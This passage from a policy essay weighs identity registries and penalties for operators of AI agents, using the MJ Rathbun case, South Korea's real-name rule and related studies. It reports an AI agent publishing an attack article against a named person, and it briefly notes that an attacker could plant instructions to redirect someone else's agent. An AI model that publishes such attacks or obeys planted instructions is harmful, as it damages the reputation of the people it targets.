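A malicious operator can also make themselves harder to trace. If running a model at home and connecting through Tor cuts the probability that each tracing link holds from 0.5 to 0.1, the operator's expected cost for an attack falls from $1,000 to $40. A tenfold increase in the sanction would raise that cost to $10,000 for operators who don't hide, but only to $400 for those who do. A larger penalty therefore gives attackers a stronger reason to hide, and mainly deters those who don't know how to.

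### Operators who could supervise

A careless operator decides whether to check what the agent publishes. The negligence test compares the cost of checking with all the harm it would prevent, but a selfish operator counts only the part they expect to pay for. For them, checking is worthwhile if

$$B < P \times p_1 \times p_2 \times s \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of checking and *P* is how much checking reduces the chance of an attack. If checking an article removes a one in a hundred chance of an attack, it is worth $10 per article at the original figures. If each tracing link succeeds 90% of the time, as it might for someone who isn't hiding, checking is worth about $32, much more than most people would charge for five minutes of reading. A sanction that would not stop a determined attacker could therefore be enough to make a careless operator supervise.

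But the threat of a penalty works only if the operator thinks about the risk. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to answer people without asking first and, as Shambaugh notes, did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack. An operator who sees no chance of an attack will not check anything, however large the penalty. A default setting that holds back posts about named people would probably work better on such an operator than a larger fine.

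Liability could also lead careless operators to hide their identity rather than check what their agents write. Opening an account with a throwaway address takes a few minutes and only has to be done once, while checking takes a few minutes for every article.

### Sanctions and the agent's own behaviour

Punishing an operator probably changes what agents do only through the operator. An agent has no job or savings to lose. A warning about penalties in its instructions might affect what it writes, as any other text might, but there seems to be no good evidence on how much this helps. According to the personality file that Shambaugh published, MJ Rathbun would "wake up fresh" each session, and its files were its memory. A sanction would affect its later sessions only if a person or the agent recorded it in those files.

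MJ Rathbun apologised after people objected to its article, which shows that criticism can change what an agent does next. But the apology came after publication and had no effect on other agents running on the same models. A vendor can change all of its customers' agents at once by retraining the model, so pressuring vendors may influence agents' behaviour more than punishing operators one at a time.

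### South Korea's real-name rule

The closest evidence on whether traceability prevents attacks comes from people, who can fear prosecution and embarrassment. From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify the identity of everyone posting on their public message boards. Lawmakers wanted to curb libel and abuse after a series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

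According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012), most websites complied with the rule by having credit agencies check details such as a user's name and resident registration number. Users did not have to show readers their real names, but websites had to keep proof of each user's identity until six months after a post came down. For readers, this was much like a pseudonymous agent ID. The rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 146 in 2011.

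#### Its effect on posts

In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared two forums in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect. On a political forum where people used nicknames, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%. Over the same months a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share was 4.66% before the rule and 4.71% after. We would expect this pattern if traceability made people more careful.

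Swearing is a poor measure of reputational harm, though. The page accusing Ines of taking bribes need not contain any swear words. Cho and Kim also counted uses of 52 slanderous expressions, which also fell, but their list included a vulgar nickname for the president. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from people insulting politicians less.

The nickname forum may also have become more polite partly because different people were posting. Across the forum as a whole, swearing fell most clearly among heavy users. But when Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn before the rule, light users became less likely to swear again and heavy users became more likely to.

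An earlier Korean study by Woo, Nah and Choi, *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010), found that slander and swearing decreased in replies to abusive posts but not in the original posts. Cho and Kim object that this study had a small sample and covered only ten days on each side of the change. If its result is right, traceability discourages people from joining a pile-on more than from starting one. That would have been little help to Shambaugh, whose attacker started the dispute with one article.

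Evidence from China is more favourable. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two investment platforms that introduced real-name checks at different times, and finds that information quality improved on the platform that adopted them. Accuracy is more relevant to Ines's needs than swearing is. But people who discuss investments may have more to lose from posting something false than someone with a grudge against an archivist.

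#### Why the court struck it down

In August 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule. The judges accepted its aim of preventing defamation and helping victims, but noted that research submitted by the responsible regulator had found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. This finding is hard to reconcile with Cho and Kim's result, but the judgment does not describe how the research measured those posts.

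The judges thought less intrusive measures would be enough. Websites could remove or block harmful posts, and investigators could usually trace someone through a network address. An attacker could avoid being traced by using another person's computer, and could get around the registration rule by using another person's name and number. Korean users could also avoid the rule by moving to foreign websites.

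The argument about network addresses is weaker for an agent that connects through Tor. But the objection about borrowed identities applies directly to agents, because an operator can pay a straw principal to register the agent. The problem of foreign websites may be worse with agents, since an agent has no social ties to discourage it from opening an account abroad.

However, Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that the court later voted 5 to 4 to uphold identity checks for message boards run by public institutions.

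### Lasting pseudonyms

A name that an account holder can't easily replace may improve behaviour even if readers never learn who the person is. For *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020) collected more than 45 million comments from the Huffington Post, a news site that changed its commenting rules twice. At first, people could open new accounts under any name. From December 2013, new users had to verify their accounts through Facebook but could keep a pseudonym. In June 2014, the site moved its comments to Facebook, where they appeared under users' Facebook names.

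Moore and colleagues scored each comment for "cognitive complexity", which they treat as a rough measure of how much people give reasons. The score rises with long words and with words such as "because" and "perhaps", and falls with expressions of certainty. Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the average score rose by 0.24 points. By comparison, an earlier study found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. Among the 8,805 people they could follow past the second change, when the site switched to Facebook names, the score fell.

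Verified pseudonyms made it harder to discard a bad reputation and start again. Moore and colleagues suggest that, under Facebook names, people wrote partly for friends and relatives and argued less with strangers. They acknowledge that the site may have changed its moderation at the same time. The study also did not measure civility or truth, so a false accusation can score well if it gives enough reasons.

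The agent MJ Rathbun had a stable name and a public record of work on GitHub, and it still attacked Shambaugh. A lasting pseudonym gives an agent's operator a reason to supervise it only if the operator values the name.

### What lawful anonymous speakers lose

Suppose a nurse uses an agent to compile and publish evidence that a named manager concealed deaths at a hospital. The article is true, but the nurse cannot be sure that a registry will keep her name from the manager. If she believes publishing carries a 1% chance of losing a job worth $50,000 to her, its expected cost is $500. That is half the expected cost Ines's attacker faced in the first example, but it may be enough to silence the nurse because she gains nothing personally by publishing.

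The Constitutional Court of Korea gave similar reasons for protecting anonymous speech. It said that people who don't know exactly what the law forbids may decide not to post, and that anonymity lets people without power criticise the majority and the state. Most websites' checks stopped foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number from posting at all.

It is hard to measure how much lawful speech such rules suppress. Woo, Nah and Choi found fewer posts and more deletions after the Korean rule began, while Cho and Kim saw no clear long-term fall in participation. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2023) found fewer malicious comments, but also fewer comments overall, after a website made users' comment histories public. We can't tell from these totals whether the missing comments included something like the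 nurse's evidence.

Moore points out in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* that defenders and critics of anonymity are describing the same protection, which lets a teenager from a repressive religious community discuss his sexuality and also lets other people abuse him for it. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, ruling parties tend to support real-name rules as a way to silence criticism.

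Registering only agents would affect fewer people than the Korean rule, because the nurse could still write the article herself. But if platforms enforce registration with proof-of-personhood checks, it would burden everyone who posts.

### Stolen records and state access

A leak of a registry's records can harm people who have never attacked anyone. Lee reports that breaches exposed the data of millions of users of Korean websites while the real-name rule was in force. The rule was only partly to blame, since most large Korean websites already checked identities when people signed up. But it prevented websites from deleting the records while a post stayed online, which could be indefinitely.

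An agent registry would contain fewer people, but many of them would have registered expecting their names to stay private. Splitting the record between two agencies protects them from a thief who breaks into one, but not from a state that can compel both to hand over their parts. He and colleagues propose choosing a design by asking whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat to operators. This is a sensible starting point, but the answer varies between operators who may have to use the same registry. A hobbyist may worry most about advertisers, and a journalist about the police.

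### Accusing the wrong person

Every step in a trace can go wrong, and the errors add up. If investigators are right 95% of the time at each of three steps (which agent wrote a page, which account ran the agent, and who owns the account), they would name the right owner only about 86% of the time and falsely accuse someone in about one case in seven.

People also make accusations on far less evidence than that. Under Shambaugh's last post, readers accused another commenter of being an AI agent promoting its own code. Someone replied that there was no proof and called the accusation defamatory, but nobody settled the matter.

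False attribution also weakens deterrence. If careful operators are blamed almost as often as careless ones, they have less reason to be careful.

#### Deliberate framing

An attacker can deliberately create false evidence. They could register an agent with stolen identity documents, post from a hacked computer, or imitate someone's writing style. Using a stolen API key would be particularly convincing, because the vendor's log would contain the text of the attack under the key owner's account. An attacker could also plant instructions that redirect someone else's agent.

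In Ines's case, suspicion would fall first on the family whose entries she rejected. Someone who disliked both her and the family could register an agent in a relative's name and have it publish the accusation. The attack would then harm both Ines and the family, and the family would look guiltier the more people trusted the registry. None of the known attacks shows signs of framing, but successful framing would leave few signs.

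Investigators can reduce the risk of naming the wrong person by requiring evidence from independent sources. Someone whose API key was stolen might show that the requests came from an unfamiliar network address, or that the payment account and the web host's records point to different people. This helps only if the accused can see the evidence and answer it before anyone publishes their name.

#### Punishment by online crowds

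Shambaugh kept his clues about the operator private because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. The operator had already written in the statement, "I'm sure the mob expects more". If Shambaugh had published a name, readers could have harassed that person at work or at home, whether or not he had identified the right person.

Cho and Kim describe a case in South Korea, before its real-name rule, in which a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted photographs of her, and within days people had revealed her identity and were asking for information about her relatives. The consequences for her were far out of proportion to what she had done. The Constitutional Court lists such exposures among the events that led to the rule.

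The deterrence argument depends partly on the informal losses that follow being identified, but nobody controls how large those losses become. A careless operator who apologises and switches the agent off could suffer more than a malicious one who is never found.

### Disclosure only under legal process

Supporters of identity schemes can reply that most of these harms disappear if a registry releases names only under legal process. Requiring a court order would keep names from crowds, advertisers and platforms, at least until the case becomes public. It would also give the nurse some protection, because many American courts require evidence that a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

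South Korea's experience shows that hiding names from readers is not enough to protect anonymous speakers. Websites kept users' names from the public, but a separate law let investigators request users' personal data. The Constitutional Court of Korea saw a significant risk that this data would be used for purposes other than the one websites had collected it for. PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement from a Korean civic group, called on websites to stop giving users' information to investigators and notes that the court dismissed the challenge to the law on those requests. The Korean system is therefore a poor test of disclosure by court order, but it shows why an independent judge should review each request.

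Even a good judge can't prevent every harm. Someone who steals the records that identify speakers doesn't need a court order. A judge who sees a valid credential and a matching vendor log may also believe that a framed person is guilty. The hospital manager has the money to apply for an order and to try again after losing, and people may stay silent because they don't trust the process or can't afford to defend themselves in it.

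Requiring legal process also weakens deterrence, because some targets will never be able to use it. If only one target in four can, the expected cost of an attack falls from $1,000 to $250, or from $3,500 to $875 if the attacker also risks the informal loss. This weaker deterrence is probably acceptable for the sake of protecting lawful speakers, since malicious operators can reduce their risk much further by hiding. But Ines should need a court order only to learn the operator's name, not to have her complaint passed on or the agent suspended.
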